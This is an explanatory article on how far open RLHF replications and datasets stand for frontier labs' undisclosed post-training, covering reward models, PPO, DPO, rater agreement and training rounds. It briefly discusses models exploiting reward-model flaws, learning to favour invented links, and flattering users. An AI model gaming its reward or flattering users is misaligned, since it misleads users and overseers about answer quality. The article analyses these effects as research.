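# How well open RLHF replications represent the post-training of frontier AI labs

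## What an RLHF replication is and what it is used to stand for

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It is one part of post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a usable assistant or agent. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, disclose little about how they now do it. Universities, non-profit institutes and some companies have built open versions, with datasets and code that anyone can download. Much of what the research literature reports about RLHF comes from these open versions, and readers often take the results as facts about the commercial assistants.

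The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates what post-training changes by comparing how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues the text with George W. Bush's name and then a string of loosely related fragments about 2006. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training that base model, replies in two sentences with his name and the dates of his two terms.

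### The three steps of InstructGPT

Most open work on RLHF builds on *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. About 40 contractors supplied the examples. After this step, the model answers questions instead of continuing them.

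The second step produced a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number for quality. Its training material is preference data: records of which of several responses a rater judged better. OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. To turn pairs into scores, the team used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that one item beats another:

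P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the response the rater preferred, y₂ the response the rater rejected, and r(x, y) the reward model's score for response y. The function σ(d) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) squeezes any difference d into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model so as to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

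In this example, the scores are invented, but the prompt comes from Lambert's lecture slides *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026). The prompt asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One response speaks of the Apollo program and a successful lunar landing; the other says that people built a special rocket. If the rater prefers the rocket answer but the untrained reward model scores it 0.5 and the Apollo answer 1.5, the difference is −1, so the formula gives the preferred answer a 27 per cent chance of winning, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other. When the scores reach 2.0 and 0.0, the probability is 88 per cent and the loss is 0.13, so further training on this pair changes the model little. Adding ten points to both scores would not affect the probability or the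 loss, because the formula uses only the difference. The formula is an assumption about how people judge; in *Lecture 2* of his course, Lambert calls it a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and stuck.

In the last step the SFT model learns to score well. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes answers of that kind more or less likely, in small increments. Ouyang and colleagues maximised this quantity:

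objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

E stands for an average, which in the first term is taken over prompts x and the answers y that the model has just written to them. π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model gave it before reinforcement learning. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that drift. In the final term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and γ sets how strongly the model is rewarded for still predicting such text well. When γ is zero, the procedure is plain PPO.

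The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. Past some point, higher scores go with worse true quality, which is called overoptimisation. If β is 0.1 and the rocket answer, which scores 2.0, has become 20 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.30, which leaves 1.70. Suppose an odd answer exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 3.0, but the model can produce it reliably only by making it a million times as likely as before. The penalty is then 1.38, which leaves 1.62, so the odd answer loses, though it would win with a smaller β such as 0.05.

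### DPO, rejection sampling and RLVR

Open groups often replace the last step, or the last two, with something cheaper. The most popular substitute is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the model that best trades reward against the KL penalty has the form π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and what remains is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the language model itself:

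loss = −log σ( β log( π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x) ) )

Basic DPO trains a model on a fixed set of preference pairs, while PPO uses on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model as it trains, so its data keeps including the model's current mistakes.

Rejection sampling uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. The model generates many answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those answers as in SFT. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a setup that samples 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, trains on the best response to each, and repeats with the updated model until the reward levels off. Because this procedure discards the other 31 responses, the model never receives the signal, present in both PPO and DPO, that a particular answer was bad.

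In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program that checks the response, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is right, whether code passes its tests, or whether an answer obeys a stated constraint. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made it popular with its R1 model in 2025. This stage uses no human preferences and no learned reward model, but it works only for tasks that a program can mark. Developers of current models typically combine it with SFT and some form of preference training. People still call such combinations RLHF, which is one source of confusion about whether anyone has replicated RLHF.

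### Three things people call a replication

In the natural sciences, replicating a published experiment means running it again to see whether it gives the same result. In post-training, that is possible only when the original team has released the necessary materials. The Allen Institute published the data, code, intermediate checkpoints and test suite for Tülu 3, making it a fully open recipe, a pipeline that outsiders can repeat from start to finish. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat InstructGPT, because the prompts came from OpenAI's customers and the company has since withdrawn the original GPT-3 models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) treats this loss of access as typical of research on commercial systems. Even when the materials exist, published RLHF results are, according to Lambert, "often noisy and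 hard to reproduce across multiple settings".

Far more often, "replication" means that an open group has matched a lab's scores. The 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 on its makers' test suite, against 75.3 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the same period. Their scores on some individual tests differed more. Tülu scored 63.0 on a set of competition maths problems where Haiku scored 68.0, and 46.5 on a test of obscure facts where Haiku scored 42.5. Haiku's average also includes one figure from Anthropic's own documents and one that Lambert and colleagues estimated statistically because they had no usable measurement. The two models also started from different base models. Matching scores shows that an open recipe can reach a given level of performance, but it gives almost no information about whether Anthropic used the same recipe, since many different recipes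 can produce the same average.

The remaining use of the word causes the trouble, because it treats the open pipeline as a stand-in for a process that nobody outside the labs has seen. Authors seldom say that they are making this substitution. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Salesforce, Amazon and Airbnb, credits RLHF with producing GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and describes it as typically done with PPO under a KL penalty. It then compares dozens of published algorithms. A reader can easily conclude that these are the algorithms used in the products.

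The RLHF stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent open recipe, shows how much a replication can differ from the lab training it is taken to represent. Its prompts come from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, but it does not use the dataset's preference labels. An openly available reward model scores every answer instead. The paper reports that the unfiltered prompts damaged coding and instruction following, and that 75,815 of the 112,052 prompts were kept. This is useful to anyone who trains on HH-RLHF, but it does not show that Anthropic met the same damage with Claude, because the reward model, the base model and the surrounding stages all differ. The experiment also provides no evidence about which prompts Anthropic uses today.

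Researchers rely on open RLHF replications because they have little else. To learn what a training method causes, someone must compare a model trained with it to one trained without it. Companies keep the weights and training data of their deployed models, so an outsider can prompt ChatGPT but usually cannot retrain it with a different reward model. Cost limits the options further. Lambert puts a serious budget for preference data at $100,000 to $1 million, more than most open groups can afford, and reports that a single experimental run in recent work on scaling reinforcement learning can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours. Controlled evidence about post-training therefore comes mostly from small open models, or from the labs themselves when they choose to publish. Outsiders who want to know whether RLHF makes assistants flatter their users, or whether a proposed safety method would still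 work in a real product, have to decide how much to trust that evidence.

### From open recipes to undisclosed pipelines

Reasoning from an open result to ChatGPT usually takes two steps, even when the author writes it as one. The first goes from fully open recipes to disclosed industrial pipelines, which companies describe in technical reports, usually without releasing the data. Meta, DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi have all published such reports. The second step goes from these to undisclosed pipelines, of which only fragments are public. The pipelines for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's leading models are undisclosed, although OpenAI disclosed the one for InstructGPT in a paper.

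A reader can check much of the first step. Suppose an academic group finds that rejection sampling narrows the variety of a model's answers. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an early family of chat models, states that Meta used rejection sampling alone up to the fourth round of RLHF and then ran PPO on top of it. The reader therefore knows that Meta used the method and at which stage to expect its effects. The report also states that only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the samples, so the smaller models learned from another model's answers. Since Meta also released the weights, the reader can test the finished model for the narrowing. The missing data still leave doubt about how strong the effect should be.

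When a lab does not disclose its pipeline, there is no report to compare the open result with. Lambert and colleagues noted that, as of 20 November 2024, no developer had released the post-training data for any of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between anonymous answers. Lambert writes in his textbook that developers of the most complex models since then have not released full details of their training either.

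Michaelov and colleagues explain why looking for the predicted behaviour in the product is a weaker check on the conclusion than it seems. A commercial assistant combines a language model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other components, so an outsider who sees a behaviour cannot attribute it to the model, let alone to one stage of the model's training. They call this the credit assignment problem. For example, an open experiment may correctly predict that ChatGPT will flatter its users, but ChatGPT may do so for some other reason. Companies also change their products, sometimes without notice, which creates a versioning problem. On one test of recognising prime numbers, performance changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

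The best-known argument for taking the second step anyway is common ancestry. Lambert notes in his slides that OpenAI hinted at having used the InstructGPT recipe for the first ChatGPT. Another argument is shared technology. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of crashes and other failures that users of open models report, argues that it is relevant to closed models because both kinds share the same architectures, the same chips and much of the same software. This is persuasive for clashes between software versions, where the shared software is what fails. It is much weaker for post-training. Claude and Tülu are both Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, but the doubt concerns the preference data, the reward models, the order of the stages and the amount of computation, which companies keep to themselves.

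The companies that publish their training methods are also not a random sample. Their reasons for openness, budgets and products may correlate with how they train their models. Lambert finds that recipes vary widely even among disclosed pipelines, which makes it harder to infer what a closed lab must be doing. If an open recipe agrees with five technical reports, that is good evidence about a sixth company of the same sort but weaker evidence about Anthropic, and no one outside Anthropic can measure how much weaker.

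### Four kinds of claim

How much this matters depends on which findings someone wants to apply to frontier labs. A training method's effect can vary with the setting, which includes the base model, the data, the raters and the amount of computation. A small study measures the effect in one or a few settings, but a claim about a frontier lab concerns a setting where nobody outside the lab has measured it.

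An existence claim is a claim that an effect occurs. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 with PPO, its performance fell on several public tests of reading, common-sense inference and translation, a drop that the field calls the alignment tax. One well-controlled case is enough to establish that RLHF can do this. Michaelov and colleagues accept evidence from a closed model without reservation for only a few purposes, and showing existence is one of them. The same effect could occur at another lab, which is a reason to look for it there. But that lab may have removed it, as OpenAI largely did by mixing the original training text back in through the γ term in the objective above.

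A direction claim is about whether an effect is positive or negative, such as the claim that RLHF makes models more truthful. It transfers from a study to a frontier lab only if the effect has the same sign in both. The InstructGPT paper reports an effect whose sign varied between models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the RLHF models generally gave more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with pretraining text mixed in did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size. A university group with the budget for only that model would have reported the opposite effect.

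Claims that rank two methods are more fragile than claims that a method helps, because they depend on the difference between two effects. If method A adds 12 points and method B adds 10 in a small study, but they add 15 and 16 at a larger scale, both methods still help but the ranking has flipped. The standard example is DPO versus PPO. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO did as well as PPO-based RLHF or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The paper appeared in May 2023, and by Lambert's account no influential model used DPO until the autumn, when several groups found that it needed a lower learning rate. If one setting can decide whether a method works well, a comparison also reflects how carefully each method was tuned. Lambert, who has built many models with DPO, estimated in his 2026 slides that it delivers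 roughly 80 per cent or more of the final performance, which is strong for a method that takes relatively little compute but differs from the original paper's ranking.

Claims about the size of an effect are the hardest to transfer to another setting. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons (±3 points). When the team added a few worked examples to the start of GPT-3's prompts, the figure fell to 71 per cent (±4), although InstructGPT itself had not changed. The margins of error cover only chance variation among these prompts and raters. A frontier lab in 2026 has a different base model, different raters and different user requests, and the margins do not account for any of these changes.

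## Preference data and raters in lab documents and open datasets

OpenAI's preference figures for InstructGPT record the choices of one group of contractors who worked from one set of instructions. Other people, or the same people with other instructions, could have given different figures. They could also have produced a different model, because the reward model learned from the same kind of choices. Whether a result from an open replication applies to a lab therefore depends partly on who judged the answers in each case, how many they judged, and whose model wrote them. Three company papers from 2022 and 2023 describe these details. The papers are good evidence of how raters shape a result, but their descriptions of lab practice are now out of date.

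### Raters at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, 2022–2023

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on 33,207 prompts. OpenAI's customers had submitted 26,584 of them, and contractors had written the rest. The rankings of responses to these prompts contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, but they hold less information than that number suggests because pairs from the same ranking repeat much of the same judgement. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data.

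OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It chose them partly for how well they agreed with its researchers about which answers were better and which texts were sensitive, with a soft cut-off of 75 per cent agreement. It then onboarded them and gave them detailed written instructions. Most of the responses they ranked came from OpenAI's SFT models and some from its PPO models, so the data was close to, but not fully, on-policy.

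A company that selects raters who agree with its researchers will tend to train a model towards the researchers' taste. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges this and describes the result as alignment to a specific group of people, mostly its labellers and researchers. It also reports two checks on how much the membership of that group matters. In the first, OpenAI hired more contractors from the same vendors without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original labellers. In the second, the team divided its labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6 per cent accuracy. But all of these people worked for the same client through the same vendors, so the checks provide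 little evidence about a different sort of rater.

Anthropic put far less effort into screening. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company collected HH-RLHF, the dataset from which *Rufus-Air* later took its prompts. The raters were crowdworkers, most of them recruited in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers read the conversations of the most productive workers, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80 per cent of the data, and kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated messages. They did not test how well the workers judged answers. They mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for lighter checking.

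Anthropic's crowdworkers made about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Anthropic's own models wrote all the responses. When the company's researchers later judged about 320 of the same pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor but suspect that the sample was harder than average. In the final phase, which lasted about five weeks, the company gave the workers newly trained RLHF models roughly every week and collected 22,000 comparisons on them.

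Meta's *Llama 2* reports 1,418,091 comparisons, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had collected. The conversations were also longer, averaging 799 tokens (word fragments) against 252 in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Prospective annotators took four tests. One had 31 questions about the quality of answers, and candidates had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26. For each comparison, those who passed wrote a prompt, chose between two responses from different variants of the model, and marked how strongly they preferred their choice on a four-point scale. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest chat model before each round of tuning.

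### Open datasets and GPT-4 as a rater

Open groups had nothing comparable. Lambert described their position in early 2024 in *Where 2024's "open GPT4" can't match OpenAI's*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects. The best-known small open recipes then, Zephyr and Tülu, used variants of UltraFeedback, a dataset that combines instructions from several synthetic datasets with ratings by GPT-4. The models that researchers were studying as examples of open RLHF had therefore been trained on an OpenAI model's preferences. Lambert said he did not know why UltraFeedback worked so much better than earlier datasets, but guessed that the quality of synthetic instructions had been improving all year.

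Size is no longer the most obvious difference between open and lab preference data. In lecture slides, Lambert cites Tülu 3 for an example preference-tuning budget of about a million prompts, in the same range as Meta's count for Llama 2. The raters still vary a good deal. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, sort the public datasets into generations. Early ones such as HH-RLHF used lightly checked human raters, the next ones, such as UltraFeedback, used GPT-4 as the judge, and later mixtures such as Skywork-Preference combined the better human and machine labels from existing collections.

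NVIDIA's dataset is an attempt to produce openly the kind of preference data that labs pay for. It contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Scale AI recruited the annotators for general, scientific and coding answers, and the company Translated recruited those for answers in other languages. The scientific questions went to people with a relevant degree, and the coding questions to people who had worked as software engineers. Three to five people judged each pair and gave a short written reason.

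Seventeen models from six companies, all popular in August 2024, wrote the responses. Every response is off-policy for any other model trained on the dataset. NVIDIA also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so a model can learn little from the dataset about when to refuse. Anthropic and Meta devoted a large part of their effort to teaching this.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters and selection | Reported agreement | Source of the responses |
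|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022, historical) | Rankings for 33,207 prompts | About 40 contractors, screened against researchers' judgements | 72.6% between raters | OpenAI's SFT models, some PPO models |
| Anthropic HH (2022, historical) | About 162,000 | Crowdworkers, chosen for their writing | About 63% with researchers | Anthropic's own models, replaced weekly in the last phase |
| Llama 2 (2023, historical) | 1,418,091 | Annotators who passed four tests | Higher on clear-cut pairs than on close ones | Successive versions of Llama 2-Chat |
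| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 | Over 6,400 people, with specialists for science, code and languages | Weighted kappa of 0.890 after filtering | 17 models from six companies |

### What the agreement figures measure

It would be easy to read the table as showing that NVIDIA's raters were far more reliable than OpenAI's. The two figures measure different things. OpenAI's 72.6 per cent is the share of cases in which two raters made the same choice. NVIDIA's figure is a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is defined as

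κ = 1 − ( Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ ) / ( Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ )

Oᵢⱼ is how often one rater gave rating i while another gave rating j, Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance, and wᵢⱼ grows with the square of the distance between the two ratings. If one rater finds the first answer slightly better and another finds the second slightly better, percentage agreement treats this as a complete disagreement about the winner, while weighted kappa treats it as a small one.

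NVIDIA also calculated its kappa after removing outliers. Suppose five people rate a pair on the dataset's scale, which runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and their ratings are −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3. The procedure keeps the three closest ratings, −2, −2 and −1, and rounds their average to −2. The final label therefore favors the first answer, and the two people who preferred the second have no influence on it. If even the three closest ratings had differed by more than two points, NVIDIA would have dropped the pair. This is a sensible way to get clean training data, but it is also part of the reason the kappa is high.

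When raters disagree more, a reward model trained on their choices learns smaller score gaps between answers. In a simplified case where every pair has one better answer and each rater independently picks it with the same probability p, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 72.6 per cent then implies that p is 0.84, and agreement of 63 per cent implies 0.75. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these choices exactly learns a score gap of log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.63 at the higher agreement rate and 1.13 at the lower.

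DPO starts from the formula for the ideal model under a KL penalty, which also gives the effect of these gaps on the model's behaviour. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one by 5.1 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. With β = 0.5, the factors are 26 and 9.5. Two teams could therefore run the same code with the same settings and get quite different effect sizes because one had noisier raters. Many disagreements between raters are differences of taste rather than mistakes, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

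Datasets also differ in how many pairs of nearly equal responses they contain. Meta's helpfulness reward model scored the annotators' preferred response higher 80.7 per cent of the time when they had called it significantly better, and 54.7 per cent of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Meta kept those close pairs in its test set. Anthropic left out every comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, and NVIDIA does not train its reward models on ties. Accuracy on one dataset therefore does not carry over to another, even for the same reward model. Meta's helpfulness model scored 72.0 per cent on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 63.2 per cent on Meta's own.

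### Instructions, checking and expertise

Companies have given raters conflicting instructions about what to prioritize. OpenAI told the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluation because it cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness. Meta asked the people who wrote example responses for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first. It also excluded from its safety comparisons every case where an annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer one. An open group that trains on any of this data adopts the priorities behind it, even if it doesn't know what they were.

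Anthropic's harmlessness data is the clearest case. The company asked workers to provoke its models and, at each turn, to choose the *more* harmful of two responses. The conversation continued from that choice, so these dialogues became steadily more harmful, while the helpfulness dialogues improved as they went on. Bai and colleagues believe that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They planned to have workers choose the less harmful response instead, and advised others to do the same. A researcher who trains on HH-RLHF and finds a sharp conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may partly be measuring an effect of the interface Anthropic used in 2022. Such a finding is weak evidence about Claude, especially if Anthropic made the change it planned.

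Preference labels also depend on how carefully raters check answers. Anthropic told its workers that lying is not helpful but did not expect them to verify much, and they often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A reward model trained on those choices can learn to score answers with links higher. NVIDIA encouraged its annotators to search the web for facts and forbade them from using language models. The same pair of answers, one with an invented link and one without, could easily get opposite labels in the two projects.

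Labs have since moved towards raters with particular skills and towards smaller units of judgement. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected its manually annotated data in languages other than English from linguists and native speakers. To teach the model to use tools such as a search engine, annotators compared two messages at a time within a longer task. If both had major problems, the annotator rewrote one. The task then continued from the chosen or corrected message. Meta started its annotators on single steps, then moved them to dialogues and finally to tasks with several tool calls. NVIDIA's annotators, by contrast, judged only the last reply in a conversation. Open preference data of that kind is a reasonable guide to how a lab trains chat answers but a poor one to how it trains an agent that acts over many steps.

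Little evidence isolates the effect of rater expertise, because a new pool of raters usually comes with a new vendor and new prompts. In NVIDIA's data, annotators from Scale AI mostly expressed a clear preference, with ratings peaking at "better" for either response, while ratings from Translated's annotators clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to take a clear position, but also that the prompts in other languages were older and easier, so the two responses differed less. Their data cannot separate these explanations. Meta reports that example responses from different vendors led to markedly different model performance, but gives no figures.

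Contractors also judge answers to prompts that somebody else wrote, and Ouyang and colleagues point out that a labeller who only reads the prompt may misunderstand what the customer wanted. Approval from users themselves, such as a thumbs-up click, would avoid that problem, but a user normally sees only one answer, may never check it, and can approve of it because it was agreeable. Training on such clicks optimises for something different from training on the choices of instructed contractors, although people call both human feedback. If a lab adds user signals to its reward, an open experiment that uses only contractors' labels leaves out one of the influences on the lab's model.

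### AI judges in place of people

An AI judge is much cheaper than a specialist, so it matters whether the two give the same verdicts. *Llama 2* reports a small test in which GPT-4 chose the better answer in pairs that Meta's annotators had already judged. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 58.6 per cent of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1 per cent of the safety pairs, where guessing would give 50. It did better than the two open reward models that Meta tried, but worse than the reward models that Meta had trained for each kind of pair, which reached 63.2 and 64.5 per cent. The test shows that a leading AI judge of the time could not stand in for Meta's raters, but it is weak evidence about the judges of 2026, because it used a one-line question and an early version of GPT-4, and many of the pairs were close.

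On RewardBench, a popular test for reward models, GPT-4 scored 86.0 per cent. Part of the gap between 86 and 58 comes from the test itself. According to Wang and colleagues, RewardBench relies partly on GPT-4's labels to determine which answers in one section are correct, and this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's labels. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 rates its own responses, and those of models trained to write like it, more highly. If an open study uses GPT-4 to label the training data, label the reward model's test items and score the finished assistant, its results may be consistent with one another but wrong about what people prefer.

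An AI judge can also change which examples a model learns from. For Llama 3, Meta had earlier versions of the model mark sampled coding answers as pass or fail on correctness and on style, and at first kept only those that passed both. Benchmark performance fell because the filter had mostly removed answers to difficult prompts, few of which met both criteria. Meta corrected this by revising some of the hardest examples until they passed. A group that applied the same filter without noticing the problem might have wrongly concluded that AI judging itself harms coding ability.

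Labs have not replaced people altogether. Wang and colleagues noted in May 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data, either directly or through vendors, even though they had the strongest models. In his slides, Lambert expects human data to remain necessary for new kinds of task, such as professional work in healthcare and law. The hiring suggests that the companies value expert judgement that their models cannot supply, but it does not show how much of their preference data comes from experts, or whether the experts compare answers, write them or design tests.

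### Why preference data may not carry over to another model

A reward model learns to distinguish the kinds of answers in its training pairs. If an early chat model mostly fails by ignoring the question, raters' choices train the reward model to detect answers that miss the point. If a later model answers every question but gets details wrong, the reward model has to score differences that were rare in the old pairs.

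In an example of such a failure from Anthropic's paper, researchers wrote two answers to a request to explain how American presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a web search. The other gave a fluent explanation with wrong figures for the electoral votes. The reward models strongly preferred the wrong explanation. Bai and colleagues suggest that this was because the models had learned only from text written by Anthropic's language models, which did not resemble a deliberately wrong answer carefully written by a person.

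Meta gives the same reason for collecting comparisons every week, and its results allow a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by using someone else's data. A reward model from Open Assistant, a volunteer project, chose the preferred answer 67.7 per cent of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 53.8 per cent on Meta's, a fall of 13.9 points. Meta's own reward model also scored 8.8 points lower on Meta's data than on Anthropic's, which suggests that Meta's pairs were harder. That leaves about five points for the mismatch in data. This estimate is uncertain because the Open Assistant model was built on a different kind of base model and Meta's had trained on part of the public data.

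In a later Interconnects post, prompted by Meta's report on Llama 3.1, Lambert recalls that his former team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tried and failed to train one model on preference data collected on another. He mentions this in a single sentence and says only that it happened on a small paid data contract. He does not describe the models, the method or the number of comparisons, so the cause could have been the mismatch between models or simply too little data. His account is a useful warning but weak evidence for a general rule.

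Meta's experience was different. It started with public preference datasets while it waited for its own, saw no harm from them, and kept them in the mix, hoping that variety would make the reward model harder to exploit. This is compatible with Lambert's account if other people's data can supplement a lab's own but not replace it. Meta could safely include old comparisons because it had over a million of its own, many of them on its latest model, whereas an open group that downloads a dataset has only the old ones.

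Bai and colleagues provide the best evidence that fresh data helps. Crowdworkers preferred the models trained with the weekly comparisons, and the advantage remained in a controlled experiment that held the amount of data fixed. Bai and colleagues note that the pool of workers changed during the project and that their work probably improved, so some of the gain may have come from better raters rather than fresher responses.

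### What the data costs

Collecting fresh comparisons on every new version of a model is expensive. In the same post, Lambert estimates that Meta probably spent $10–20 million or more on preference data. He bases this on "the Llama 2 numbers and other rumors", so it is an informed guess. It covers only the data for the final model and may leave out much experimentation. If it is roughly right, even the low end is ten times the top of his range for a serious budget. His earlier post mentions contracts between Scale AI and the biggest labs worth six to eight figures, which is consistent with the estimate.

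Labs also spend their money on a different part of the pipeline than open groups do. Lambert quotes Thomas Scialom, who led alignment for Llama 3, as saying he would spend his whole alignment data budget on preferences and none on further example responses. Lambert argues that too many open groups were doing the reverse, because example responses are easy to generate with another model. He also thinks the old rule of thumb for RLHF, 10,000 good instructions and 100,000 preferences, no longer describes how companies work, though he considers the early papers still right about the general direction.

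### Which claims depend most on the raters

Most of these differences don't undermine claims that a behavior can occur. For example, crowdworkers did reward broken links, which is reason enough to check any model trained on human preferences for invented sources.

The direction of an effect is less likely to carry over from an open replication to a lab when raters judge the behaviour directly. Suppose an academic group trains on HH-RLHF and finds that RLHF makes a model invent more sources. A lab whose raters open every link could use the same algorithm and find that its model invents fewer. The same could happen with refusals, hedging and flattery, because one line in the rater instructions can reverse which answer raters prefer. The risk is lower for side effects that raters weren't judging, such as the model becoming worse at translation.

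Rankings of methods depend heavily on where the compared answers came from. DPO on a fixed set of GPT-4 labels and PPO with new human comparisons every week differ in both algorithm and data, and most open groups can afford to test only the first combination. Lambert wrote in early 2024 that if Meta had released its data and code, it would have been much easier to find out whether RLHF needs reinforcement learning and whether off-policy data is good enough. Open studies of the two algorithms can still be correct for the data they use, but a lab with a steady supply of fresh preference data is choosing between different options.

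Claims about the size of an effect are the most vulnerable to differences in preference data. The reliability of the raters, the share of close pairs and the age of the responses all affect how much training changes a model, and their effects can run in opposite directions. For example, clean labels make the measured effect larger, while responses from an outdated model may make it smaller. Knowing only that a lab used the same algorithm and number of comparisons as an open study therefore gives little basis for predicting even the rough size of the effect at the lab.

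## Training rounds and stages in lab documents and open recipes

New preference comparisons are useful to a lab only if it trains again after collecting them. Company reports from 2024 onwards describe pipelines that repeat stages, or split into parallel branches and merge again, while most open recipes run two or three stages once each. The effect of a stage can depend on the stages before and after it, so this difference limits how well open results represent the labs' post-training.

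### One round of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a post-training cycle that Meta ran six times. Each round started with new human comparisons, collected much as they were for Llama 2, except that annotators could also edit the response they preferred. The edited response ranked above the original, so some prompts had three ranked responses.

Meta then trains a reward model on all the comparisons it has so far, leaving out pairs with similar responses. Next, it performs rejection sampling on the annotators' prompts, typically drawing 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the previous round's best chat model. It runs SFT on the selected answers, synthetic examples for particular skills, and a small amount of human-curated data. For the largest models, SFT lasts 8,500 to 9,000 steps.

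DPO comes last and uses mostly the newest comparisons. Its loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected responses, so it can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one drops further. Meta added a term to counter this, weighted at 0.2, that rewards keeping the preferred response probable. It also averaged the weights of models trained with different data or settings.

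By this description, SFT starts from the base model in every round, not from the previous round's chat model. Data carries over from one round to the next, and it improves because better models write better answers for annotators to compare. An open group that keeps training the same weights for six rounds would be using a different method, because its model would drift further from the base each time.

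Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta trained DPO on new comparisons in every round, so DPO may not outperform PPO on a fixed public dataset.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the cost of post-training

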